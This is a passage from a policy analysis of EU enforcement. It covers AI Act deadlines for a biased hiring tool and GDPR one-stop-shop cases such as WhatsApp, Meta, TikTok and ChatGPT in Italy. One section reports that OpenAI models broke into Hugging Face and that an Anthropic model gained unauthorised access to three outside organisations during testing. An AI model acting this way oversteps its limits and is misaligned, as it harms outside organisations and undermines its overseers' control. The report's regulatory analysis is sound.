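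| Tool | Commission settles the dispute | 6 months from the same notification |
| Model | Spanish authority asks for action under Article 88(2) and the AI Office decides | No limit |
| Model | American company answers questions | Set by the AI Office case by case |
| Model | AI Office evaluates the model and talks to the company | No limit |
| Model | American company replies to preliminary findings | At least 21 days, no fixed maximum |
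| Model | Commission decides on measures or a fine | No limit |

If 15 working days take three weeks, the fixed periods before Spain can restrict the tool add up to 73 days. Applicants in Spain would be protected from then on, while other countries might have to wait another three months, or six if someone objected, for a total of about five and a half or eight and a half months. These totals exclude the three steps without a fixed limit, and the evaluation alone could take longer than all the fixed periods together.

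The total time for the model can't be calculated, because the only period the law sets is a 21-day minimum to protect the company. If the American company had also made the tool, the AI Office would have had four months to say whether it would act, but no deadline for finishing the case.

An authority can move faster than these legal limits require, and the firm may correct the tool as soon as someone shows it the problem. But rejected applicants cannot tell from the Act when anyone will deal with the cause.

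### Staff, contact points and money

The lack of deadlines matters more if the authorities are short of staff. The amendment of July 2026 requires the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, but it sets no number of posts and makes those resources subject to the EU's budget procedure. The Commission had estimated that its proposed role over AI systems would need 53 extra posts, and Pour Demain wanted at least 160 people supervising models by 2030.

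The AI Office can recover the full cost of its work from system providers that break the rules. But this does not fund investigations that find no breach, and the fines go to the EU's general budget. The scientific panel can add expertise, although its 60 members also serve 27 countries. When a national authority asks for the panel's help, the AI Office must consider how much capacity the experts have left.

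In March 2026, Marcelin counted eight contact points for the 27 member states, which is still the clearest figure at national level. Until a country names a contact point, its authority cannot properly use the request procedure that guarantees an answer within four months.

National budgets are harder to compare. Article 70 of the Act requires member states to report every two years on their authorities' funding and staff. The reports go to the Commission and then to the AI Board, but the article does not require anyone to publish them. An authority with all the powers in Article 79 but only two or three AI specialists could still need many months to evaluate one product.

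### If the AI Office declines

The AI Office might decline to investigate the American model because the flaw does not seem systemic, the documentation looks complete or other cases are more urgent. The Spanish authority can still proceed against the Portuguese tool under Article 79, or under Article 82 if the firm has complied with the Act but the tool remains harmful. It can also share its test with the Italian and Polish authorities, which could then run it on the tools sold in their countries. If the risk is serious in at least two member states, the authorities can propose a joint investigation. Three national orders would take much more work than one measure against the model, but they would protect many of the same people.

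The authority might also threaten to fine the American company if it refuses to sign the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires. This power is untested. The agreement concerns the help the company owes to one customer, so it would not justify an order to repair the model for everyone.

The Spanish authority is in a weaker position when the American company also makes the tool. The AI Office must then explain its refusal, but Article 75(2a) provides no appeal, and the Spanish authority cannot take over the case against the company. It can act only against the Spanish employer, for example if the employer fails to have competent staff oversee the tool.

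Spain could go to the EU's Court of Justice, which can rule that the Commission has unlawfully failed to act. Spain would have to show that the Commission had a duty to act, which would be difficult because Articles 88 and 93 set out only what authorities and the Commission "may" request. A member state might have a better chance if the AI Office missed the four-month deadline for an answer, although it would obtain only the answer.

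### The first inquiries under the model powers

The AI Office's powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose company represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests under them on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

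Two of those inquiries, the formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, concern serious incidents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, did not name the companies but said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

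The published dates differ slightly. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) places the requests to the two companies in October, not August. There may have been a general round in August and a second round in October about the incidents.

Whether the Act covers the incidents is disputed. Lawyers cited by Constantin say the AI Office cannot act on these tests because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support because it requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The companies can reply that the article binds only providers of models already on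 the market. The Commission therefore has a stronger case if it can connect an escape to a model the company was selling in Europe, or to safety procedures the company used for such a model.

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. According to Bloomberg's sources, proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected organisations based in the EU.

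The speed of the first requests is mildly encouraging for the rejected job applicants, because the AI Office sent formal questions without waiting for a long series of informal talks to fail. But those incidents had already attracted wide attention, involved some of the most advanced models, and concerned cybersecurity, which the code of practice treats as a priority. A hiring case would probably begin with a handful of complaints to a national authority, followed by that authority's request to the AI Office, which has no deadline to answer.

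The legal dispute would also differ, because the American company's model is already on the European market and the research exemption would not protect it. The company would instead argue that biased hiring is not a systemic risk and that its documentation is complete. The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to settle either point, even if they end in fines.

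## How cross-border cases are decided under the GDPR

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on models only since August 2026, so there is little experience of how it and the national authorities handle a shared case. Data protection authorities have shared cases since May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply. Under the one-stop-shop, the other authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decision. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board ("the Board") settles the dispute. Its members are the heads of the national data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor.

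### Choosing the lead authority

If a woman in Madrid thinks a social network with its European headquarters in Dublin is misusing her data, she can complain to the Spanish authority, but that authority will not usually decide the case. Under Article 56, as reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 56 GDPR Competence of the lead supervisory authority*, the lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main establishment. This is normally the company's central administration in the EU, unless another of its EU offices decides how to use personal data. The Spanish authority would therefore pass the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which has led many of the best-known cases because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

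The Spanish authority may keep a case that concerns only an establishment in Spain or substantially affects people only in Spain. If authorities disagree about where a company has its main establishment, the Board decides. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, and any national authority can act against it.

### From investigation to final decision

Article 60 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires the lead authority to share relevant information with the other authorities and to send them a draft decision "without delay". The article originally set no deadline for the investigation, so a lead authority could spend years on a case before sending a draft. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025) now adds time limits.

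Once the draft arrives, the concerned authorities, meaning those whose residents are affected, have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If none objects, the draft binds them all. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it sends out a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to object again. If it rejects the objection, it must refer the dispute to the Board under Article 65, but has no deadline for doing so.

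The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority and can take a second month if the case is complex. If it still cannot reach that majority, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority, with the chair breaking a tie. The lead authority must then adopt a final decision within a month of being notified of the Board's decision, and the company must comply in all its EU establishments. The fixed periods for a disputed draft add up to about four and a half months, not counting any revised draft or the time the lead authority takes to consider the objections.

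If the authorities reject the complaint, a different authority issues the decision. In the Madrid example, this would be the Spanish authority, so the woman could challenge the decision in a Spanish court instead of an Irish one.

### Urgent national measures

In exceptional circumstances, Article 66 lets a concerned authority bypass this procedure and immediately order provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. If the authority thinks final measures are urgently needed, it can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board must adopt within two weeks by simple majority. An authority can also go to the Board without ordering provisional measures itself if the competent authority has failed to act on an urgent problem.

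The authority normally has to show that the matter is urgent. But if it has sent another authority a formal request for assistance and received no proper reply within a month, the law presumes urgency. This gives a concerned authority some leverage over a lead authority that ignores its requests, but much less over one that replies on time and investigates slowly.

### The WhatsApp inquiry

On 10 December 2018, the Irish authority opened an inquiry into whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data. The inquiry also covered people who did not use WhatsApp but whose phone numbers the company obtained from its users' contacts. Several complaints and a request from Germany's federal authority had raised the issue, but the Irish authority opened the inquiry on its own initiative and handled the individual complaints separately.

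According to the European Data Protection Board's *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021), an Irish investigator completed a report in September 2019, and a separate decision-maker took over in October. WhatsApp received a preliminary draft in May 2020 and a second draft, on penalties, in August. The other authorities received the full draft decision on 24 December 2020, and eight of them objected, including two from Germany.

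The Irish authority offered compromises in April 2021. Italy withdrew one objection, but no compromise satisfied all the others, and on 3 June the Irish authority referred the dispute to the Board. The Board decided on 28 July. The Irish authority adopted its final decision on 20 August and announced it on 2 September.

| Stage | Limit in the GDPR at the time | WhatsApp case |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the inquiry to draft decision | None | 745 days |
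| Draft decision to referral | Four weeks for objections, none for the referral | 161 days |
| Referral to the Board's decision | One month, or two in complex cases, plus two weeks if there is no two-thirds majority | 55 days |
| Board's decision to final Irish decision | One month from notification | 23 days |

Three-quarters of the 984 days had passed before the other authorities saw the draft. The Irish authority spent much of that time consulting WhatsApp, which commented on the investigator's report and both later drafts, and commented twice more after the objections arrived. When arguing about which year's turnover to use for the fine, the Irish authority pointed out that consulting other authorities can add a lot of time between a draft and a final decision. That helps explain the 161 days, but not the two years before it consulted the other authorities.

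### Why the fine rose

The Irish draft proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. The final fine was €225 million, at least four and a half times as much. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2021) attributed the increase to a "clear instruction" from the Board.

Part of the dispute was over the GDPR's rule that the total fine may not exceed "the amount specified for the gravest infringement" when a company breaches several provisions through the same or linked uses of data. The Irish authority had worked out a fine for each of three breaches. It took the phrase to mean the largest of these fines, so it proposed to impose only that one. The German, French and Portuguese authorities thought the phrase referred to the legal maximum for the most serious breach, so the fine could take all three breaches into account.

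The Irish authority argued that its reading was the literal one and that other authorities had applied the rule in different ways. It also said it could still raise a fine that was too low to deter a company. The Board sided with the objectors, reasoning that under the Irish reading a company that committed many linked breaches would pay no more than one that committed only the worst of them.

The authorities also disagreed about the size of the fine. Germany's federal authority called the proposed sum "hardly noticeable" for the Facebook group, which owned WhatsApp, and noted that the breaches affected 326 million users and 125 million other people. The Irish authority replied that Germany gave turnover more weight than the GDPR allows and relied on a principle of German law. Poland also objected that the fine was too low, but the Board dismissed its objection because Poland had not explained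 how the draft decision would endanger people's rights.

Italy wanted the decision to give weight to an earlier Dutch investigation, which it thought showed that WhatsApp had long known its duties. The Irish authority was cautious partly because it feared that this would make the decision harder to defend in the Irish courts. A lead authority has more reason than the objecting authorities to avoid a doubtful argument, because it has to defend the decision at home.

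### WhatsApp in the courts

WhatsApp rewrote its European privacy policy in November 2021, so users received clearer information within a few months of the decision. But it also challenged the Irish decision in Ireland and the Board's decision before the EU's General Court. The Irish court paused its case to wait for the European one.

In December 2022, the General Court refused to hear WhatsApp's case. It regarded the Board's decision as an intermediate step and held that WhatsApp could challenge only the final Irish decision, in an Irish court. WhatsApp appealed, and on 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that ruling in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board*. The judges noted that the decision was final on every issue before the Board and left the Irish authority no discretion over the result. The decision therefore directly concerned WhatsApp,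 which could challenge it in the EU courts.

The case then went back to the General Court. More than seven years after the inquiry opened, no court had ruled on whether WhatsApp had broken the law. The fine was probably still unpaid, because the Irish authority needs a court to confirm a fine before the state can collect it.

The delay could continue for years. In 2025, Ireland's Court of Appeal decided that a separate appeal by Meta, formerly Facebook, should not wait for the WhatsApp litigation. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary, *Meta Platforms Ireland v Data Protection Commission*, the judges estimated that waiting could take another forty months if the Court of Justice sent WhatsApp's case back, as it later did. Forty months from February 2026 is June 2029, ten and a half years after the WhatsApp inquiry began.

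The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026) quotes the company calling the Board an "unelected authority" that should answer to the EU courts. The complaint was reasonable, because the Board had required a much larger fine and the Irish authority could not refuse. Companies can now challenge the Board's decision in Luxembourg and the lead authority's decision at home, and one court may wait for the other.

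Court challenges can delay a remedy even when the authorities agree. In April 2025, the Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China, and ordered it to make the transfers lawful within six months or suspend them. The other authorities had accepted the decision, so the Board had no dispute to settle. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* records that the Irish High Court put both transfer orders on hold that November, until it could hear TikTok's appeal. TikTok had argued that compliance would mean moving thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. The court required the company to tell its users more about the transfers in the meantime. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear the Irish authority's appeal against the High Court's decision to put the orders on hold.

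### Meta's advertising and the scope of an investigation

The WhatsApp dispute was mainly about the Irish authority's conclusions. In a group of cases about Meta's advertising, the authorities also disagreed about what the Irish authority should have investigated.

In 2018, the privacy group noyb filed complaints on behalf of people in Belgium, Germany and Austria about how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used their data for behavioural advertising, which selects adverts based on what people do online (McCann FitzGerald, *General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System*). The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, such as the person's consent or the need to perform a contract. Meta claimed that personalised adverts were part of its contract with users.

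The Irish authority's drafts accepted that Meta could in principle rely on a contract. The Board disagreed in December 2022, and in January 2023 the Irish authority announced fines totalling €390 million for Facebook and Instagram. The Board also told the authority to open new investigations into whether the three platforms used special categories of data, such as information about people's health, religion or sexuality.

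The Irish authority took the Board to court over this instruction. It accepted that the Board could settle disputes about a draft, but argued that the Board had no power to make it investigate additional issues and write new draft decisions about them. The dispute mattered because a lead authority has to allocate its own staff, and a power to order new investigations could let other authorities set its priorities.

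Under the Irish authority's position, other authorities could object only to what an investigation covered, so a lead authority could have kept an issue from the Board by leaving it out. The General Court of the European Union ruled for the Board in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* on 29 January 2025. According to the Irish authority's account, the court held that an objection can concern the scope of an investigation, so the Board can order the lead authority to widen it or carry out a new one. The court also ordered the Irish authority to pay costs, and the authority lists the proceedings as concluded.

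Noyb had meanwhile sued the Irish authority in Dublin, alleging that it had failed to investigate other issues connected with the same three complaints. It withdrew that case two weeks before the General Court's judgment and agreed to contribute to the authority's costs.

The one-stop-shop produced a decision against Meta on its main legal argument, more than four years after the complaints. It was much less effective on sensitive data. The dispute over the Board's powers took two years, and the complaints were more than six years old when it ended. The Irish authority's list of new inquiries announced in 2025 includes none on this subject, although the authority may have done the work by extending an existing case.

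### Facebook Belgium and the right to go to court

In the Belgian case, the authorities and courts first had to establish who could bring it. The Belgian privacy authority sued three Facebook companies in a Belgian court in September 2015, before the GDPR existed. It wanted them to stop tracking Belgian internet users across websites with cookies, social plug-ins and pixels. SCL's *CJEU sets out rules for exercising national supervisory authorities’ powers* (2021) explains that the case also concerned people without Facebook accounts.

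The court accepted jurisdiction in 2018 and ruled against Facebook, which appealed. In May 2018, the GDPR's one-stop-shop took effect and made the Irish authority the lead for Facebook. The appeal court in Brussels therefore had to decide whether the Belgian authority could continue its case over Facebook's conduct after that change, and in May 2019 it referred the question to the Court of Justice.

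In *Facebook Ireland and Others* (15 June 2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an authority other than the lead authority may go to court only if the GDPR gives it competence over the matter and it follows the cooperation procedures. Lexgo's *CJEU clarifies competence of non-lead supervisory authorities in cross-border GDPR infringements* lists situations in which such an authority can act, including urgent cases and cases that the lead authority has decided not to handle. The company does not need to have an establishment in the authority's country.

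The Belgian Data Protection Authority welcomed the ruling and emphasised in *Facebook case the CJEU has ruled* that it could go to court where cooperation did not work properly. That is a generous reading of the ruling, because an authority that is merely dissatisfied with the lead authority's progress still has to fit its case into one of the exceptions.

The Irish authority was not a party to the case, so it had no decision or delay of its own to defend. Facebook argued for the Irish authority's exclusive role, and plainly benefited from any doubt about who could sue the company. The one-stop-shop did not yet apply during the first years of the litigation, but uncertainty over competence then held up the case for at least another two years. The ruling clarified the law for other authorities but did not in itself give Belgian internet users a remedy, because the case still had to return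 to Brussels almost six years after it began.

### Hamburg, Norway and urgent action

Other authorities can use urgent measures to bypass a slow lead authority, but the European Data Protection Board does not always support them. In 2021, after WhatsApp changed its terms, Hamburg's authority temporarily banned Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes, then asked the Board for final measures. The Board's *EDPB adopts urgent binding decision* (2021) reports its finding that Hamburg had shown neither a breach nor sufficient urgency. The Board instead told the Irish authority to investigate, which returned the case to the lead authority.

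Norway had more success against Meta in 2023. It is not in the EU, but it applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. After the Board rejected Meta's argument about its contract with users, the Irish authority gave the company three months to make its advertising lawful. In April 2023, Meta changed its legal basis for most of its behavioural adverts to "legitimate interest", but it still did not ask users for consent.

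The Norwegian authority, Datatilsynet, also thought this was unlawful and did not want to wait for Ireland to decide. On 14 July 2023, it issued a temporary ban on behavioural advertising without valid consent on Facebook and Instagram in Norway. The ban ran for three months from 4 August, with a penalty of one million kroner for each day that Meta failed to comply. An Oslo court rejected Meta's request to suspend the order.

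Norway could not renew its order indefinitely, so in September it asked the Board to act. The Irish authority said that it and the other authorities were already assessing Meta's compliance, including the company's new plan to ask users for consent. The Board did not think this was enough. On 27 October, it instructed the Irish authority to ban Meta from relying on a contract or legitimate interest for behavioural advertising anywhere in the EEA. The Irish authority issued the ban on 10 November, a week after Norway's order had expired.

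A ban covering 30 countries followed the Norwegian order in less than four months. But Norway could build on an investigation that had begun in 2018 and a breach that the Board had already found, whereas Hamburg was asking the Board to establish a breach for the first time. The ban was also limited, because Meta could continue its behavioural advertising if it obtained valid consent. In November 2023, Meta began offering European users a choice between agreeing to the adverts and paying a monthly fee, which led to a new dispute over whether consent was freely given if users had to pay to refuse.

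## How long GDPR cross-border cases take

The WhatsApp inquiry took 984 days to reach a decision, and litigation over it continued into 2026. Well-known cases may not be typical, though, and it is hard to find out how long an ordinary cross-border case takes because most published figures count cases opened or closed rather than their duration. The figures also count different things, including complaints, investigations, drafts and final decisions, so two sides can quote correct numbers and still disagree.

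### The criticism of Ireland

In 2021, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, counted 164 cases of Europe-wide significance for which Ireland's Data Protection Commission was the lead authority. It found that 98 per cent of them were unresolved as of May that year, three years after the GDPR took effect. According to ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases*, the Irish authority had sent the other authorities four draft decisions in that time, while Spain had sent 41 with a smaller budget and fewer staff. ICCL apparently treated a case as unresolved until there was a draft decision, since the 160 cases without one make up 98 per cent of the total.

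The Irish authority's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, told ITPro that the figures were inaccurate and called for a peer review of statistics across the EU. He said the authority had received more than 1,200 cross-border complaints from other authorities and had resolved over 600 of them.

Both sides could be right, because ICCL counted major cases and Doyle counted individual complaints. If a company gives someone a copy of their data after the Irish authority steps in, the authority can count one more resolved complaint, but ICCL's count of draft decisions stays the same. ICCL's finding is good evidence that major investigations were slow to reach the other authorities, but it does not show that the Irish authority had neglected 98 per cent of the people who complained.

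*5 years* (2023), ICCL's follow-up, uses the Board's public register of final decisions from May 2018 to November 2022, plus three Irish decisions from January 2023. Its best-known finding was that the Board had overruled 75 per cent of Ireland's decisions in EU-wide cases. That is six out of eight decisions, and the total is so small because ICCL left out amicable settlements. ICCL also counted a decision as overruled whenever the dispute had led to a binding decision by the Board, even though the Board sometimes rejects objections, as it rejected Poland's in the WhatsApp case. ICCL adds that the share would be 88 per cent without the three January decisions, but that would leave five decisions, and no whole number out of five gives 88 per cent.

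The number of decisions matters more than the percentage, because eight in more than four and a half years is very few for the authority that leads on Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok. Enforcement was also limited elsewhere, as ICCL found only 28 fines and 49 orders to comply in the register for the whole of Europe.

### The figures for 2025

The table combines 2025 figures from the European Data Protection Board, which counts cases for all the authorities, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which counts its own. Law firms' summaries of the Irish numbers differ, so the table uses those in the authority's annual report.

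| Who counted | What they counted | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The Board | New cross-border cases in its register | 414 |
| The Board | One-stop-shop procedures started | 1,299 |
| The Board | Final decisions in those procedures | 572 |
| The Board | Binding decisions on disputes | 0 |
| Irish authority | Valid cross-border complaints received as lead authority | 315 |
| Irish authority | Cross-border complaints concluded | 208 |
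| Irish authority | Amicable settlements among those concluded | 163 |
| Irish authority | Cross-border complaints rejected or dismissed | 34 |
| Irish authority | Final decisions under the one-stop-shop | 7 |
| Irish authority | Cross-border inquiries open at the end of the year | 53 |

New cases across Europe rose by 18 per cent, from 350 in 2024 to 414, and procedures rose by 32 per cent, from 982. The 2024 figures come from McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, a law firm's summary. The higher number of final decisions, 572, does not show that the authorities are clearing their backlog. Many of the decisions probably ended older cases, and some may only record settlements, which the Board's register also included when ICCL examined it.

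In 2025, the Irish authority concluded 43 per cent more cross-border complaints than in 2024, but it received 107 more than it concluded. Since May 2018, it has concluded 1,519 of the 1,927 complaints it has handled as lead authority, leaving 408 open. At the 2025 rate, it would need about two years to conclude those, even if it received no new ones.

Formal decisions are much rarer than settlements. Six of the seven Irish decisions under the one-stop-shop concerned individual complaints, mostly about accessing or deleting data. Four of these six ended in reprimands, one with an order to change company policies, and two found no infringement. The seventh, the TikTok decision, was the only one with a fine.

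The privacy group noyb has calculated that about 1.3 per cent of cases before European data protection authorities end in a fine. This figure leaves out reprimands, orders and settlements, any of which may give complainants what they wanted, and some of the remaining complaints will have been unfounded. It also doesn't account for the size of the fines. In 2025, according to the Board, Slovakia's authority imposed 542 fines totalling about €469,000, while Ireland's imposed four totalling €531 million. A country could raise its rate by issuing hundreds of small fines without pursuing any large technology company.

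### How long individual inquiries took

The two annual reports also give dates for particular inquiries. The table compares some of Ireland's cross-border inquiries, including one into WhatsApp, with inquiries that concerned only Irish bodies.

| Irish inquiry | Type | Start | Stage reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's information for users | Cross-border | December 2018 | Final decision, August 2021 | 2 years 8 months |
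| TikTok's data transfers to China | Cross-border | September 2021 | Final decision, April 2025 | 3 years 7 months |
| Meta's refusal to give a user certain data | Cross-border | User's request in 2018 | Preliminary draft, October 2025 | About 7 years |
| Facial matching by the Department of Social Protection | Domestic | July 2021 | Final decision, June 2025 | 3 years 11 months |
| Data breach at Dublin's education and training board | Domestic | Breach reported in November 2018 | Final decision, June 2025 | 6 years 7 months |
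| Ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory | Domestic | October 2019 | Draft decision, December 2025 | 6 years 2 months |

The domestic inquiries were at least as slow as the cross-border ones. The one-stop-shop cannot have caused their delays, because no foreign authority had to agree to the result. In the hospital case, the Irish authority finished its inquiry reports in March 2021 and then took four years and nine months to issue a draft decision.

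These six cases are not a fair sample. All except WhatsApp's appear in the 2025 reports because they reached an important stage that year, so old cases are probably over-represented. Some authorities work faster on national cases. Estonia's authority took 19 months to fine a medical wholesaler €3 million for poor security, though that case was probably simpler than TikTok's.

### Fewer disputes

The Board made no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025. It regards this as "progress in building consensus", and some evidence supports that view. In 2025, another authority objected to an Irish draft decision about a closed Microsoft account. The Irish authority revised the draft, and all the others accepted it without involving the Board. The Board also recorded 4,200 voluntary requests for help between authorities in 2025, compared with 376 formal ones.

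But a lead authority that finishes few major cases gives the others little to dispute. Ireland concluded only one large cross-border inquiry in 2025, the one into TikTok. Authorities can also avoid disputes by keeping an investigation narrow or delaying a difficult draft decision, and neither would show up in these statistics. The evidence of consensus is fairly convincing for individual complaints, which produced hundreds of decisions and no deadlock, but there have been too few recent decisions in major cases to tell whether authorities agree on those.

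### Settlements

Seventy-eight per cent of the cross-border complaints that Ireland concluded in 2025 ended in settlements. ICCL gave a similar figure of 83 per cent for earlier years, based on the Irish authority's statistics.

Complainants often want a settlement. Of all the complaints the Data Protection Commission received in 2025, 42 per cent were solely about access to personal data. Someone refused a copy of their data usually cares more about getting it than about a formal finding against the company. The figures do not include how long settlements took, so it is less clear that complainants get their data quickly.

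A settlement may leave the infringement unexamined for everyone except the person who complained. ICCL calculated that 87 per cent of cross-border complaints to Ireland concerned the same eight companies. If one of them routinely ignores requests, it could settle with the few people who complain and keep ignoring the rest. ICCL argues that settling with repeat offenders, or over matters likely to affect many people, goes against the Board's guidelines. The totals do not show how many settlements concerned the same practice at the same company, which one would need to know to test this.

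### Large fines, paid late

It is hard to call the Irish authority inactive. It has issued €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, by its own count, and in 2025 it accounted for 46 per cent of the value of all GDPR fines in Europe. (The privacy professionals' association IAPP (2025) puts the Irish total at €4.5 billion.)

Criticism of the delays is much harder to rebut. The TikTok fine came more than three and a half years after the inquiry began, and the accompanying orders are on hold while the company appeals. Ireland also collects very little of the fines it imposes in any one year. In 2025 it collected €125,000, all from Dublin's education and training board, which did not contest the fine in court.

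### Why cases take so long

Critics and regulators have proposed several explanations, which apply to different stages of a case.

A shortage of staff could explain much of the recent pressure on Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Its new cases of all kinds rose by 45 per cent in 2025, to 16,160, while its budget rose by about €1 million, to €29.12 million. It had 295 staff at the end of the year. The authority says many people now use AI to write their complaints, which makes the paperwork longer and more complex. A staff shortage is a less convincing explanation for the early years. ICCL found that European data protection authorities' combined budget doubled between 2016 and 2022 and that Ireland's was among the five largest in the EU. Spain's 41 drafts also suggest that money was not the main obstacle, although Spain may have had easier cases.

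The GDPR left many procedural steps to national law, including much of how an authority hears a company's side. In every case, the Irish authority invites the company to respond to its proposed findings. In 2025 it issued 92 provisional decisions but only ten final ones. These steps protect companies from unfair decisions, and a court might overturn a fine if the authority skipped them. They also help explain why purely domestic cases take so long.

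Of the complaints that the Irish authority leads, 67 per cent were first lodged with another country's authority. If the Irish authority is short of lawyers or follows a slow procedure, people in Spain and Poland have to wait as well. Concentrating cases in one authority does not in itself slow investigations, but it means that authority's delays affect people across Europe and spare capacity elsewhere does little to help.

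**Companies' conduct.** The European Data Protection Board lists seven pending challenges by Meta, WhatsApp or TikTok to its binding decisions, in addition to the WhatsApp case that returned to the General Court in February 2026. In Dublin, LinkedIn is appealing against a €310 million fine from October 2024. The High Court spent three days in December 2025 on the appeal's preliminary questions, such as whether a company may introduce evidence it never showed the authority. It had not ruled by the end of the year.

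Most of this litigation delays the remedy and doesn't explain why decisions take years, but companies can also slow down an investigation. In December 2025, Meta went to court over the preliminary draft in the access case, before the other authorities had a formal draft to consider. TikTok told the Irish authority throughout its inquiry that it did not store European users' data on servers in China, then admitted in April 2025 that it had stored some there. The Irish authority had to open a second inquiry into that storage in July.

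### New deadlines from April 2027

The European Parliament and Council responded with Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, *additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), which sets deadlines for the stages where the GDPR had none.

| Step | New limit |
|---|---|
| First authority forwards a complaint to the presumed lead | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority confirms that it is competent | 6 weeks |
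| Lead authority sends the others a summary of the key issues | 3 months after confirming |
| Lead authority sends a draft decision | 15 months after confirming, or 12 in simple cases |
| Lead authority responds to objections with a new draft or refers the dispute to the Board | 3 months after the period for objections |

The summary of key issues is meant to bring out disagreements earlier. It sets out the facts, the legal questions and the proposed scope of the investigation, and the other authorities have four weeks to comment. If the authorities cannot agree on the scope of a complaint-based case, the lead authority must ask the Board for an urgent decision. After that, they can reopen the scope only in limited circumstances. In the cases about Meta's advertising, the authorities were still arguing about scope after the Irish authority had written its drafts.

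Authorities can use a quicker procedure with a 12-month limit when the scope is clear and earlier decisions settle most of the issues, provided no concerned authority objects. The lead authority can extend this limit by up to two months if national law requires separate proceedings. An authority can also close a complaint about individual rights, such as access or deletion, early if the company has ended the alleged infringement. The complainant has four weeks to object. The lead authority can still investigate the company afterwards, which partly addresses the concern that settlements hide repeated infringements.

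In complex cases, the lead authority may extend the 15-month deadline once, by up to 12 months. The other authorities can object, but the lead authority decides. The deadline is also suspended while the Board settles a dispute over scope.

With the extension, the new rules would have allowed the WhatsApp case to take the two years and eight months it did. The Irish authority produced its draft in 745 days, over nine months more than the normal limit but within the extended one. If every step took the maximum time allowed, including the extension, a disputed case could last almost three years from the lead authority's confirmation to its final decision, even without a revised draft or a dispute over scope.

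It is also unclear when the 15 months begin for an inquiry that an authority opens on its own initiative, as Ireland did with WhatsApp. The period starts when the lead authority confirms its competence under Article 4(6), but that provision describes what happens after a complaint.

Missing a deadline has limited consequences. A late draft or decision remains valid, so a company cannot escape a fine because the authority was slow. If a complainant sues an authority for failing to handle a case, the court must take the missed deadline into account. Another authority can impose provisional measures in its own country without proving urgency, but only if it had warned that action was needed and the lead authority has missed an extended deadline.

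The rules apply from 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), and the investigation deadlines cover only complaints made and inquiries opened after that date. The deadlines therefore won't apply to any of the 53 cross-border inquiries that Ireland had open at the end of 2025. For a complaint made at the start of April 2027, a draft might not be due until September 2028, or September 2029 with an extension.

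Dale Sunderland, one of Ireland's three data protection commissioners, broadly supports the regulation but told IAPP that there was a "question mark" over the time limits. His authority already uses about 45 per cent of its staff on complaints, not counting those on large-scale enforcement, and he said the deadlines could create a significant need for more resources. He is concerned that they could take staff away from investigations the authority starts itself. The risk is real because the deadlines apply to minor complaints as well as important ones and the regulation provides no extra staff, so an authority could meet every deadline for individual complaints and still do less about practices that affect millions of people.

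The digital rights network EDRi warned in *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025) that the final text might entrench old problems and create new ones.

Better figures should at least make it possible to judge the results. The new regulation requires the Board to publish each year the average length of concluded cross-border cases, separately for complaints and for investigations that authorities open themselves. The Board and the national authorities have also begun a project to count their work the same way.

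## AI cases that several European authorities have already handled

European authorities have reacted to AI chatbots much faster than they did to WhatsApp. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT ten days after a data leak, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek two days after first writing to the companies behind it. Final decisions have taken far longer, and some cases still have none. The authorities have had more effect on the chatbots than on the models inside them.

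### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, payment details. On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The leak was a fault in the product, but the Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training the model on personal data, that the chatbot gave false information about people, and that there was no check on users' ages.

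OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so there was no lead authority and the Garante could act without anyone else's agreement. Every other authority could have done the same, but none imposed a block. Spain opened an investigation, German authorities sent questions, and in April the European Data Protection Board set up a task force to exchange information.

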